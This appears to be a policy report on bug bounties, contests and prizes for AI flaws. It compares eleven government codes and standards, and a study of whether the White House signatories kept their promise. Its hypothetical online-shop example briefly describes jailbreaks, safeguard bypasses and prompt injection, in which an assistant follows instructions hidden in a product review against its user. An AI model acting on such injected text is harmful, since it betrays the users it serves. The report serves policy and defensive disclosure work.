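# Bug bounties, contests and prizes for finding flaws in AI models: what governance codes ask for and when each scheme fits

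## What bounties, contests and prizes for AI flaws are

A bug bounty is an offer of money to outsiders who find and report faults in a company's product. Software companies have made such offers since the mid-1990s, mostly for security holes. Some artificial intelligence (AI) developers now also pay people who find ways to make an AI model leak data, give dangerous instructions or treat users unfairly. Others accept reports without paying, run timed competitions, offer prizes that a panel awards, or hire testers.

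Participants in these schemes look for flaws. A flaw is any way an AI system fails that its developer or users would want to know about. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed this deliberately wide term because "vulnerability", the established word in computer security, covers only weaknesses that damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. The wider term also covers failures such as a hiring model marking down women. A flaw need not have caused harm. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "incident" once harm has occurred.

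### Five arrangements and one leaked order

Suppose an online shop runs a chat assistant on a language model rented from an AI developer. A customer asks where her parcel is, and the assistant answers with a stranger's name, address and purchases. The shop's arrangement for handling such flaws determines what she can do about the leak and what she gets for reporting it.

| Arrangement | What triggers payment | Who may take part | Who bears the cost if nobody finds anything |
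|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure channel: a published route for reporting flaws | Nothing, unless the owner adds a bounty | Anyone | The people who looked |
| Bounty: a standing or time-limited offer to pay for findings | Each valid finding that meets the stated rules | Anyone, or invited people only | The people who looked |
| Contest: a time-limited competition for a fixed prize fund | A place in the final ranking | Entrants who meet the rules | Entrants lose their time; the organiser has still paid to stage it |
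| Judged prize: an award for the best work on an open question | A panel's verdict | Entrants who meet the rules | Entrants lose their time; the organiser has still paid the panel |
| Contracted testing: outside experts on a fee | Time worked | Experts whom the developer picks | The developer |

If the shop has only a disclosure channel, the customer fills in a form. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes a template policy for organisations that have none. Under the model policy in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, the shop would answer her within five working days and aim to finish triage within ten. Triage means checking whether a report is valid and new, and how serious it is. The shop then fixes the fault, or closes the report as a duplicate, as out of scope or as useful information that needs no repair. She may get a public thank-you, but the template states that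 the organisation offers no money.

She may first have trouble finding out whom to tell, since the fault could lie with the shop or with the company that built the model. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients of AI flaw reports do not pass them on by default, so the finder has to write to each company separately.

If the shop runs a bounty, the same report earns a payment, which usually rises with the severity of the flaw. Under the bounty rules of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, credit goes to the first person to report a unique vulnerability that leads to a change in code or configuration. Under a rule like this, someone who reported the shop's leak a day later would get no credit. Bounty rules also commonly include a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue, ban or otherwise punish people who test in good faith. A customer who wants to go back and check whether the leak repeats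 would have good reason to read it first.

A bounty's sponsor pays for results and not for the time spent searching, which can add up to a lot of unpaid work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran one bounty on a prototype safeguard, and 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. Only a method that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions counted as full success.

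For a contest, the shop might open a copy of the assistant, stocked with fictitious customers, for two weeks and divide $50,000 among the ten entrants who extract the most data. What the leaked order earns now depends on what the other entrants find, and an entrant who finishes eleventh gets nothing. The shop knows the total prize cost in advance, which it does not with an open-ended bounty.

A judged prize suits a question when nobody can specify in advance what a right answer looks like, such as why AI shop assistants mix up their customers. An entry that explains why a whole class of assistants confuses one customer's records with another's might win, while one that only shows a single leaked order would be weak. A panel has to judge the entries.

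In contracted testing, the shop pays two specialists a fixed amount for three weeks' work, whether or not they ever see a stranger's address. Such testers often work as a red team, which *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) describes as a structured effort to find flaws by adopting an attacker's mindset and methods. A developer's own staff can also form a red team. The customer with the parcel isn't involved unless the shop also keeps a disclosure channel open.

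### Where the fault sits

At least four different faults could have shown the customer a stranger's order. The program that looks up orders may fail to check who is asking. This is an ordinary security vulnerability, a weakness in software that lets someone reach data they should not have, and it would exist even if the shop used no AI. Or the lookup may be designed to fetch any order, with the shop relying on an instruction to the model to keep other people's orders private. If an oddly worded question gets past that instruction, the fault is a safeguard bypass, or jailbreak. A third possibility is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a product review and the assistant reads the review and follows them against its user's wishes. Finally, if the shop trained the model on old orders, the model may have reproduced one of them, which is called training-data extraction.

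Bias is also a flaw in model behaviour, though it would show up differently from a leak. For example, an assistant could steer people with certain surnames towards more expensive goods without leaking anything.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) sets out a respectable view, the outcome-oriented position, that these distinctions matter little. On this view, a command that exposes sensitive data has exposed a vulnerability, whatever the mechanism. Companies' own rules partly support this. Piao and colleagues coded each type of AI flaw mentioned in AI vendors' reporting policies as in or out of scope. Unauthorised data access was in scope in all nine mentions, prompt injection in ten of fourteen, jailbreaks in three of eleven, and hallucination (a model stating falsehoods as fact) in one of seven. The customer would therefore do better to report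 that she could read another person's order than that she had jailbroken a chatbot, even if both are true.

The outcome view does not cover flaws where no traditional security property has failed, however. When a user talks a model into explaining something dangerous, nobody's account has been broken into. Google says it excludes jailbreaks partly because each one only "impacts a user's own session". Any harm falls on third parties outside the system. The differences between a model and an ordinary program cause the most trouble for flaws of this sort.

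### How a model flaw differs from a software bug

A conventional bug normally recurs when someone repeats the same input under the same conditions. A language model picks each word partly by chance, so the same request may fail one day and succeed the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switched between refusing and answering an identical harmful request. The average switching rate was 7.8% with the randomness setting at zero and 19.4% with it at 1.0. Testing each request only once misclassified 7.6% of them.

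A report of one bad answer may describe an accident that never recurs, so organisers have some reason to turn it down. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), a single, non-repeatable case of a model printing credit card details would not have qualified for Anthropic's new bounty. But a flaw that appears rarely can still be a serious risk, because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose the shop's assistant leaks an order in 5% of attempts, each independent of the last. The chance of at least one leak in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which comes to 64% after twenty attempts and 95% after sixty, so an attacker with an afternoon to spare will very likely get a customer's address. For hijacked AI agents, OpenAI (2026) requires that the behaviour reproduce at least half the time, and a report of this leak would fail a rule like that.

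Cattell and colleagues make the more general point that users expect machine-learning systems to make mistakes. One misfiled email is therefore almost no evidence of a flaw in a spam filter, whereas a simple method for evading the filter is strong evidence of one. Some failures, surely including the disclosure of a stranger's home address, are unacceptable even once. Others become a problem only when they happen often, and somebody has to decide case by case which kind a failure is.

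Flaws in AI models are also hard to repair. The standard comparison is with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for, say, a surname. Programmers can prevent it completely by writing the query so that the database never treats the field's contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 NCSC post, David C argues that nobody can do the same inside a language model, because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and only predicts what comes next. Developers can train the model to prioritize its instructions, mark which text is data, and block known phrases, though attackers can reword those endlessly. These measures reduce the failure rate but don't eliminate failures.

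The shop can still restrict the lookup tool so that it returns only the orders of whoever is logged in, and then no wording will extract a stranger's. David C recommends this type of remedy, a fixed limit outside the model on what the system can do. It works because the orders are in a database, and the shop controls access to it. When a model has learned something dangerous in training, the developer can't block access to it in the same way and has to retrain the model, add filters, or accept that some of the risk remains. Flaws in models are also harder to verify. Cattell and colleagues note that most consumer models run on the developer's own servers, where users cannot see which version they are using, and once the developer has changed the model, nobody outside can reproduce the original problem.

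Whether an output is a failure depends on what the system was supposed to do. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy, and Cattell and colleagues define it as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. In a variant of the shop example, the assistant tells a man what his wife has ordered for his birthday on their shared account. The shop's policy may not settle whether this is a leak, so a triage team will have to decide. In the policies that Piao and colleagues read, harmful or insecure output was in scope ten times and out of scope twelve times, and seven vendors justified exclusions by saying that the reported "attack" was expected behaviour.

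The developer writes the policy and also judges complaints against it. Cattell and colleagues worry that a finder can collect examples that look damning but reveal no real defect, and that a developer can dismiss a sound report on statistical grounds that nobody else can check. They propose that developers publish each model's intent and scope in detail, and that an independent panel settle disputes.

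### From browser bugs to paid jailbreaks

Mozilla's *Keeping GenAI technologies secure is a shared responsibility* traces the bug bounty to Netscape, which offered one for its web browser in the mid-1990s. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked whether AI vendors should pay for AI-specific exploits, whether governments or charities might pay where vendors would not, and what "patching" an AI system would mean. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues recommended that developers pilot "bias and safety bounties". They thought a bounty might be worth paying even without a ready fix, since users benefit from accurate documentation, but warned that there might be too few bounty hunters to give strong assurance. In 2021, Twitter held a competition to find bias in its image cropping. The same year, Avin, Belfield and colleagues repeated the bounty proposal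 in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* and insisted that the main burden of finding flaws stay with developers.

The first big AI bounty, which OpenAI (2023) announced on 11 April 2023, covered only conventional security. It offered $200 to $20,000 per finding, and a day later Fortune (2023) counted 14 vulnerabilities, with most rewards between $200 and $300. The launch rules, which TechTarget quoted, excluded model safety issues because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Users had to report those issues through a separate feedback form.

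That July several developers promised the White House to encourage outside reporting of flaws, and in October Google began rewarding reports on its generative AI products. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, counted more than 140 reports in the first year, about one in six of which led to a mitigation. Bounties for jailbreaks themselves came in 2024. In June Mozilla launched 0Din, a third-party bounty on other companies' models that pays for safeguard bypasses, among other findings (Mozilla, *0Din*, 2024). In August Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. Anthropic had already been paying invited researchers for model safety issues, so Axios was not quite right when it wrote at the time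 that no technology company had a formal process for paying for safety flaws in chatbot outputs.

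## What codes, standards and laws ask for

Governments and standards bodies often ask AI developers to accept reports of flaws from outsiders, and less often to pay for them. Of eleven codes, standards and laws dating from July 2023 to December 2025, six call for a bounty in some form, and three of those also name contests or prizes. None of the eleven legally requires AI developers to run such a scheme.

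Six of the texts date from 2023. In July several companies made the promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, and a second version, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, followed in September. In October the G7 issued the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* and a longer *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The same month, ahead of a summit on AI safety, the UK government published a survey of good practice, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. The sixth text is a US law, *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")*, which contains the AI provisions of the annual defence authorisation act.

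Sixteen organisations then signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The remaining four texts are from 2025. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a second draft of its guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), in the same month that the UK government released its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that sets out safety and security rules for the most advanced models. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, developed the European standard *EN 304 223* (2025) from the UK cyber security code.

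This is a deliberate selection of prominent, government-backed texts on advanced AI and AI security, and most of them deal with outside reporting, so bounties probably appear in them more often than in AI codes in general. The counts don't cover companies' own safety policies, US state laws, bills before Congress, the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's separate profile for generative AI, or the frameworks of Singapore, Canada, Japan and China.

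### Eleven texts compared

Each row of the table describes clauses on outside reporting. The EU code has two rows because it covers bounties in two places, with different force.

| Text | Legal force | Disclosure channel | Bounty | Contest or prize for flaws | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Voluntary promise by companies | Reporting encouraged, no channel specified | "Commit to establishing", as one of several options | Same clause | Weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors"; an existing bug bounty may serve instead |
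| White House, September 2023 | Voluntary promise by companies | As in July | As in July | As in July | As in July |
| Hiroshima guiding principles, October 2023 | Voluntary guidance | "Encouraged to consider" | None | None | "Issues and vulnerabilities", undefined |
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Voluntary guidance | "Encouraged to consider" | "Encouraged to consider", as an example | Same clause | "Issues and vulnerabilities", undefined |
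| UK government, *Emerging processes*, October 2023 | Information only | Listed as a practice | Mentioned as a comparison, not requested | None | Model behaviour, including bias |
| U.S. Congress, defence act, December 2023 | Statute binding the Defense Department | None | "Shall develop", "may carry out" | None | AI models; "bug" undefined |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Voluntary promise by companies | Commitment to "incentivize" reporting, no channel specified | None | None | "Issues and vulnerabilities", undefined |
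| NIST, second draft, January 2025 | Draft of voluntary guidelines | Recommended | Suggested practice | None | Model behaviour and software, where misuse could follow |
| UK government, cyber security code, January 2025 | Voluntary code | "Shall" publish a policy | None in principles 1 to 9 | None in principles 1 to 9 | Security of AI systems |
| Samwald and colleagues, Measure 3.5, July 2025 | Voluntary to sign; a way to show compliance with EU law | Example to "take into account" | Example to "take into account" | None | The model |
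| Samwald and colleagues, Appendix 4.5, July 2025 | Same | "Will", with alternatives allowed | "Will", with alternatives allowed | None | Software and networks |
| ETSI, December 2025 | European standard | "Shall" publish a policy | None | None | Security of AI systems |

Seven of the eleven documents call for a disclosure channel or something close to it: both Hiroshima texts, both British ones, the NIST draft, the EU code and the ETSI standard. Six call for a bounty: the two White House versions, the Hiroshima code, the defence act, the NIST draft and the EU code. Only the White House versions and the Hiroshima code also name contests and prizes.

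These numbers overstate independent support for bounties because several of the texts copy one another. The two White House versions share a clause, the Hiroshima texts are a pair, and the ETSI standard repeats the British code nearly line by line. Grouped by origin, the texts come from eight sources. Five of these call for a bounty, including the White House and the G7, which clearly borrowed its wording from the White House.

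The firmness of a clause's wording doesn't always match its legal force. The British code follows standards bodies in using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but it defines "shall" as a requirement for the voluntary code. A company that ignores a "shall" therefore breaks no law, though it can't claim to follow the code. The American defence act is a statute, but it uses "may" for running the bounty itself. No text in the table combines legal force over developers with a firm verb and a bounty that covers model behaviour.

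Most of the texts are firmer about testing by experts whom the developer selects. The companies that made the White House commitments promised internal and external red-teaming, with help from independent experts. The Seoul signatories made a similar promise. Under the EU code, signatories "will ensure" that qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or they searched early and found no one suitable.

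### The White House promise

The bounty promise, titled "Incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities", is the fourth of eight commitments and falls under security. The companies accept that AI systems may have weaknesses even after thorough red-teaming. They commit either to setting up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" that reward people for responsibly reporting weaknesses, unsafe behaviour among them, or to adding AI systems to a bug bounty they already run.

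What the promise requires depends on how one reads that alternative. The words about unsafe behaviour are attached to the new bounties, contests and prizes, so a company could claim to have kept its promise if its ordinary security bounty covers the servers and apps around a model, even if that bounty excludes reports about the model's output. On this reading, OpenAI's bounty of April 2023, which excluded model safety issues, would be enough. But the alternative may also be just another way of rewarding reports of the same weaknesses, in which case a bounty that excludes unsafe behaviour would not be enough. The second reading fits the purpose better, because the whole sentence is about weaknesses that red-teaming has missed, and red-teaming as the commitments describe it is largely about behaviour. The commitments do not give anyone the job of deciding which reading is correct.

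They also leave the design of the scheme entirely open. There is no minimum reward, no minimum duration and no rule about who may take part. A single prize, open for a week to a handful of invited researchers, would arguably be enough. (Whether the signatories went on to run anything is a separate question, and the evidence on it is mixed.)

The two versions cover different models. The July version applies to generative models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", which it illustrates with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2. It does not cover those models themselves. The September version applies to models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model. If a smaller developer whose best model was well behind GPT-4 released a better one that was still behind GPT-4, only the September version would cover it.

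"Current" is also ambiguous. If it means the frontier as of July 2023, practically every flagship model that a leading developer has released since then is in scope. If it means the frontier at the time of each release, a model is covered only if it beats everything then on the market, so a company in second place would have no obligations. The list of named models supports the first reading, because the list would be pointless if it went out of date within months. That support is limited, though, because the drafters introduced the list with "e.g.", which makes the named models only examples.

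The commitments have no end date. The companies intended them to remain in effect until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force, but neither version specifies whose regulations count. In January 2025, NIST still listed them among the existing public commitments with which developers might align their transparency reports. The documents are now on the Biden administration's archived website, but archiving them does not release the companies, which made the promises in their own names.

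The commitments have always been voluntary, but on their own wording they most likely still stand for any company that has not withdrawn them. A company could argue that the EU's AI Act ended them, because it regulates the safety and security of the same sort of model. But it is doubtful that a law for the European market releases a company from a promise made to the American government. That reading would also have the odd result of replacing a promise to reward findings with a European code that usually lets a signatory do something else instead.

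### How the wording weakened

Three months after the first White House text, the G7's Hiroshima code reused the White House phrase "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" in a much weaker sentence. Under the code's second action, organisations "are encouraged to consider, for example," helping third parties and users to find and report problems after deployment, "such as through" these schemes. A developer can therefore follow this part of the code by considering a bounty and deciding against it.

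The Hiroshima code uses firmer language in its sixth action, on security, which refers to "a commitment to have in place a vulnerability management process". The code also drops the White House's example of unsafe behaviour and doesn't indicate whether a jailbreak is one of the "weaknesses" it mentions. But it is broader than the White House text about who may report. It mentions users alongside third parties, so the customer who saw a stranger's order in the online shop would count, and it adds that reporting mechanisms should, where appropriate, be accessible to a diverse set of people.

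In the Hiroshima guiding principles, the same sentence ends at "deployment" and does not mention bounties, contests or prizes. The omission is more likely due to brevity than to a decision against rewards. The drafters announced that a code of conduct based on the principles would follow, and that code adds detail in many places, including a list of specific dangers to test for.

The UK government's October 2023 paper shows a clearer change of mind about bug bounties. It lists nine processes for frontier AI companies and notes that leading companies had already committed to six of them in July. One of the six corresponds to the bounty promise, but the government calls it a "reporting structure for vulnerabilities" and uses bug bounties as an analogy for it. The government also warns that the bug bounty model "cannot be straightforwardly applied" to flaws in models, partly because it is hard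 to define a qualifying flaw in advance.

What remains is a request for a disclosure channel, and an unusually broad one. The paper lists eight kinds of problem that a developer could accept reports about:

- jailbreaks
- prompt injection
- extraction of private information
- ways to misuse a model that the developer has not yet addressed
- models that act against what their users want
- poisoned training data
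- bias and discrimination
- poor performance, such as a healthcare chatbot whose wrong answers hurt patients

Someone who found that a hiring model marks down women could report it under this list, but not under most security policies. The paper also invites developers to publish what they learn about how well different incentives work, so it still leaves room for rewards. But all of these measures are optional. The government stated that it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies", and that some of the measures might turn out to be infeasible or undesirable.

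British officials have since become more interested in paying for reports of flaws. Rowe reports in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the NCSC and the UK's AI Security Institute have drawn up suggested principles for "Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes" and for the unpaid equivalent. They advise developers to have mature arrangements for security management and disclosure first, because otherwise they may mishandle the reports. They offer this advice to developers who have decided to run a scheme, and do not ask anyone to start one.

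At Seoul in May 2024, the signatories affirmed a list of best practices that closely follows the eight headings of the White House commitments. One item is "to incentivize third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". The list leaves out the White House sentence that specified bounties, contests or prizes as the means. A bounty satisfies the Seoul wording, but so might incentives that don't involve money, such as crediting finders publicly, giving them better access to the developer's models or promising not to sue them.

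The Seoul text's promise of public transparency also doesn't cover this item. Eight numbered undertakings follow the list of best practices, and most of them concern risk thresholds and what a company will do when a model crosses one. In the seventh, companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they have carried out the first six. Those six don't include outside reporting of flaws, so a signatory can keep the seventh without disclosing what incentives, if any, it offers for such reports. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page.

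### Two bounty clauses in the EU code

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and the code of practice is one way for them to show that they meet those duties. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign it have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance by other means, but Samwald and colleagues state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. By April 2026, 28 organisations had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, which had joined at Seoul, was not on the Commission's list.

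Only that chapter mentions bounties, and it applies only to the few providers whose models the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. Under Measure 3.5, signatories monitor a model for as long as it is on the market to check whether its risks are still acceptable. They "take into account" eleven example methods, joined by "and/or". Bug bounties are fourth on the list, after user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and incident forms, and before methods such as public leaderboards, conversations with affected groups and social media monitoring.

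A signatory therefore has to give bounties some thought, which is more than the G7 asks. It may then decide to use only user feedback and an analysis of its own logs. The measure does not require it to record why it decided against a bounty, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether it had thought about one at all. Measure 9.1 refers signatories to the same eleven methods for tracking serious incidents, but uses the verb "consider".

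The monitoring is meant to gather information about a model's capabilities, tendencies and effects, so a bounty under Measure 3.5 would most sensibly pay for reports of bad model behaviour. But the measure uses only the term "bug bounties", and a company that takes the term in its usual sense could set up a bounty for security holes and treat the item as done.

The same measure is much stricter about independent external evaluators. Signatories "will provide" an adequate number of them with free access to the most capable version of the model, to its written-out reasoning where that exists, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Models similar to ones already judged safe are exempt. The code protects these evaluators from retaliation, on conditions that include following the company's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. In effect, a signatory needs such a procedure, and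 it can't delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. The measure gives evaluators free access but not payment, and they have to apply to the company and meet its published criteria.

The second bounty clause, in Appendix 4.5, is the table's firmest request that developers run a bounty. It comes from a different part of the code, on protecting models from theft and intrusion. Signatories set a "security goal", which names the kinds of attacker they intend to keep out, and "will" adopt the measures in the appendix to meet it. One measure is "competitive bug bounty programs" that invite the public to test the security of the company's "public-facing endpoints". These are any parts of its systems that strangers can reach over the internet, such as a login page or the interface that customers' programs use to send requests to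 a model. It is not clear whether "competitive" means that the rewards should match the market or that participants should compete.

Measure 6.2 lets a signatory replace any listed measure, including the bug bounty in Appendix 4.5, with another that achieves the same objective. The objective of that bounty is to check the integrity of the company's network software, so hired penetration testers, who try to break into a system under contract, might qualify. A company that makes the swap must justify it in the report on the model that it sends to the AI Office, the EU body responsible for these rules. By contrast, Measure 3.5 doesn't require a company to explain why it has no bounty.

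The code's strongest bounty clause, in Appendix 4.5, is for security flaws rather than flaws in model behaviour. It covers a researcher who discovers that a developer's interface lets strangers read stored files, but not one who talks the model past its safeguards and gets instructions for a weapon, since no one has broken into the network. The clause also carries the qualifier "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks". It applies to the most capable closed models, because the code's security commitment exempts any model less capable than one whose parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model) are free to download, and stops applying to a model once the company publishes that model's own parameters.

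Appendix 4.5 separately calls for secure channels through which third parties can report security issues, with the same freedom to substitute an equivalent. The EU code therefore has a default reporting channel and a default bounty for security issues. For flaws in model behaviour, it has a compulsory route for approved evaluators and a list of suggestions for the general public.

### An American draft and an American statute

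NIST's draft contains the most direct request in the table for a bounty on model flaws. Practice 6.5, "Create bounties for issues related to misuse risk", recommends that developers set up a programme to reward researchers who find model flaws and disclose them under the developer's published policy. NIST defines model flaws as issues that could lead to misuse, "including weaknesses in model safeguards". This clearly covers jailbreaks but probably not bias in a hiring model, which can cause harm without anyone misusing the model.

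The draft also sensibly places the bounty after other measures. Practice 6.3 recommends policies that protect and reward people who report problems, with formal procedures for hearing concerns from employees, contractors and the public. Practice 6.4 recommends that developers publish a disclosure policy for model flaws and a safe harbour for researchers who act in good faith. Practice 6.5 then adds the bounty. For each practice, the draft lists documents that would show whether a company has followed it. For the bounty, these are the programme's terms and instructions for submitting a flaw. An outsider could check both in a few minutes, but could not check so quickly whether a company had followed wording such as "take into account" or "encouraged to consider".

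NIST has no power to impose these practices. The draft presents them as suggestions that may not suit every context, and says other practices may achieve the same objectives. It covers only "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which announced the draft, calls the practices voluntary and invites comments until 15 March 2025. The text in the table comes from that draft and is not settled American guidance.

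The defence act is the only statute among the eleven. DefenseScoop's *Compromise NDAA includes AI bug bounty program* reports that the Pentagon had already used bug bounties to find ordinary cyber weaknesses. Lawmakers wanted something similar for AI models. Section 1542 gave the department's chief digital and AI officer 180 days to develop a bounty for "foundational" AI models being built into military work, if Congress funded it. The act became law on 22 December 2023, so the deadline was 19 June 2024.

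Congress required the department to design a bounty but did not require it to run one. The officer "shall develop" the programme and "may carry out" that programme. Under a further paragraph, the section cannot be read as making the bounty a condition of using an AI model. AGORA, the archive of AI policy documents that reproduces the act, overstates the requirement when it summarises the act as directing the Secretary of Defense to "implement" a bounty. The only other firm requirement was to brief the defence committees within a year on the bounties that the officer thought relevant and the long-term plans for them.

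Section 1542 requires the Secretary to ensure, "as may be appropriate", that the department's contracts allow for participation in the bounty. A company that sold a model to the Pentagon might then have to let bounty hunters test it, but only if the department decided to run the programme and insisted on the term. Congress did not define "bug", so it is unclear whether the word covers dangerous advice from a model.

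The next section of the act, Section 1543, required a prize competition to evaluate tools that detect or watermark AI-generated content. The competition was not about finding flaws in AI models, and the authority for it expired at the end of 2025. But the section shows that Congress is willing to mandate a prize, since it uses the words "shall establish" and sets a deadline of 270 days.

### A compulsory channel without a reward

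The British cyber security code and the ETSI standard take the opposite approach to NIST's draft by requiring a disclosure channel without mentioning rewards for finding flaws. Under provision 6.4 of the British code, developers and system operators "shall" put in place and publish a vulnerability disclosure policy that is "clear and accessible". ETSI repeats this word for word as provision 5.2.2-4. None of the provisions under the standard's thirteen principles mentions a bounty, contest or prize. The standard recommends but does not require ("should") independent security testers, whom a company would pay for their time.

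"System operators" are organisations that use an AI model in their own infrastructure, so under this provision both the online shop and the company that built its model would have to publish a policy. This partly solves the customer's problem of not knowing whom to tell, but neither text requires the shop and the developer to pass reports to each other.

The provision now has more formal status, though its wording hasn't changed. It began in a voluntary British code that 80% of respondents to a government consultation endorsed in principle. ETSI included it in a technical specification in April 2025, then adopted the specification as a full European standard that December. Under ETSI's timetable, national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard. A companion document explains how to assess whether an AI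 system conforms. ETSI (2026), the announcement of the standard, describes it as a set of baseline requirements, and one would perhaps not expect a baseline to include cash rewards.

An assessor checking a company against this provision will look for a clear, accessible, published policy, but will find no guidance on what the policy must cover. The standard is about security, and it defines "adversarial attack", "data poisoning" and "guardrails" but not "vulnerability". It does require developers to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks, which ETSI defines to include crafted inputs that make a model produce unintended results, so there is a fair case that the policy should cover jailbreaks. A company that reads "vulnerability" narrowly could publish a policy for security flaws in its website and servers, send reports about the model's answers to a feedback form, and still claim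 to conform.

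## Whether developers run the schemes they promised

By the end of 2024, eight of the sixteen companies that had signed the White House commitments had published evidence of a bounty that covered AI. These were the seven that signed in July 2023 and Adobe, one of the nine that signed later.

The evidence comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence only in what the companies had published up to 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6% of them and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

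The commitment on outside reporting averaged 34.4%, the second-lowest score of the eight commitments. Companies could earn one point on each of two indicators. The first was for a new bounty, contest or prize that rewarded reports of flaws in the company's main AI model or system, was open to outsiders, and had enough public detail for people to see how it worked and how to join. The second was for extending an existing bug bounty to AI systems.

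| Signatory | Signed | New bounty, contest or prize | AI added to existing bounty | Scorers' reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Invitation-only bounty for model safety issues, later extended to universal jailbreaks |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | New AI bounty; Copilot bounty under existing terms |
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Bounty launched in 2023 and, according to the scorers, expanded to model issues |
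| Amazon | July 2023 | No | Yes | Existing programme accepts reports on generative AI |
| Google | July 2023 | No | Yes | Existing programme extended to attacks specific to generative AI |
| Meta | July 2023 | No | Yes | Existing privacy and security bounty includes its language models |
| Inflection | July 2023 | Yes | No | Closed pilot for invited researchers |
| Adobe | September 2023 | No | Yes | Existing bounty extended to Firefly, its image generator |
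| Cohere | September 2023 | No | No | Invitation-only bounty with too little public detail |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | No | No | Bounty not stated to cover AI systems |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | No | No | Prize pool for a difficult test of AI models, not for finding flaws |
| Palantir | September 2023 | No | No | Existing bounties do not mention AI |
| IBM, Nvidia, Stability AI | September 2023 | No | No | No relevant evidence |
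| Apple | July 2024 | No | No | Bounty covers its cloud computing system, which the scorers did not count as AI |

### What the scores can and cannot show

The 34.4% average score understates how many companies kept the promise as the White House worded it, which was to start a new scheme or add AI to an existing one. Google added AI to an existing scheme but scored only 50%. If either step is enough, eight of the sixteen companies, or 50%, kept the promise.

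Some of the points look generous, however. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for its April 2023 bounty, whose launch rules excluded model safety issues. This seems to conflict with their requirement that a new scheme reward reports of such issues. The bounty also began three months before the White House promise, so the promise can't have caused it. Inflection earned a point for a closed pilot, while Cohere's invitation-only bounty earned nothing. With only two indicators, one such judgement changes a company's score by 50 percentage points and the average by about three.

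A company could score zero without breaking its promise. The commitments apply only to models above a certain level of capability, but Wang and colleagues scored each company on its main model or system, whether or not it was above that level. As far as they knew, Palantir didn't develop frontier models at all, so they gave it full marks by default for protecting model weights (parameters). They made no such allowance for outside reporting. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

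A company might also have run a scheme without publishing anything about it. That possibility is a serious concern for commitments that require secrecy, such as guarding model weights. It matters less for bounties because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a company that wants reports has good reason to advertise. A private bounty for invited researchers may still leave no public trace. Secrecy doesn't explain the gap in Salesforce's case, since the company publicly counted its bug bounty towards the promise without stating that the bounty covered its AI systems.

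The points are a poor measure of how good a scheme is. A company gets the same mark regardless of how much it has paid out or whether it fixes the flaws people report. It can also earn the point for having a bounty even if it refuses every report of a jailbreak.

### The wider industry

Most AI companies never signed the White House commitments, so a study by Piao and colleagues gives a better idea of what is normal in the industry. They took 264 vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and read whatever each had published about reporting vulnerabilities, tracking changes up to August 2025.

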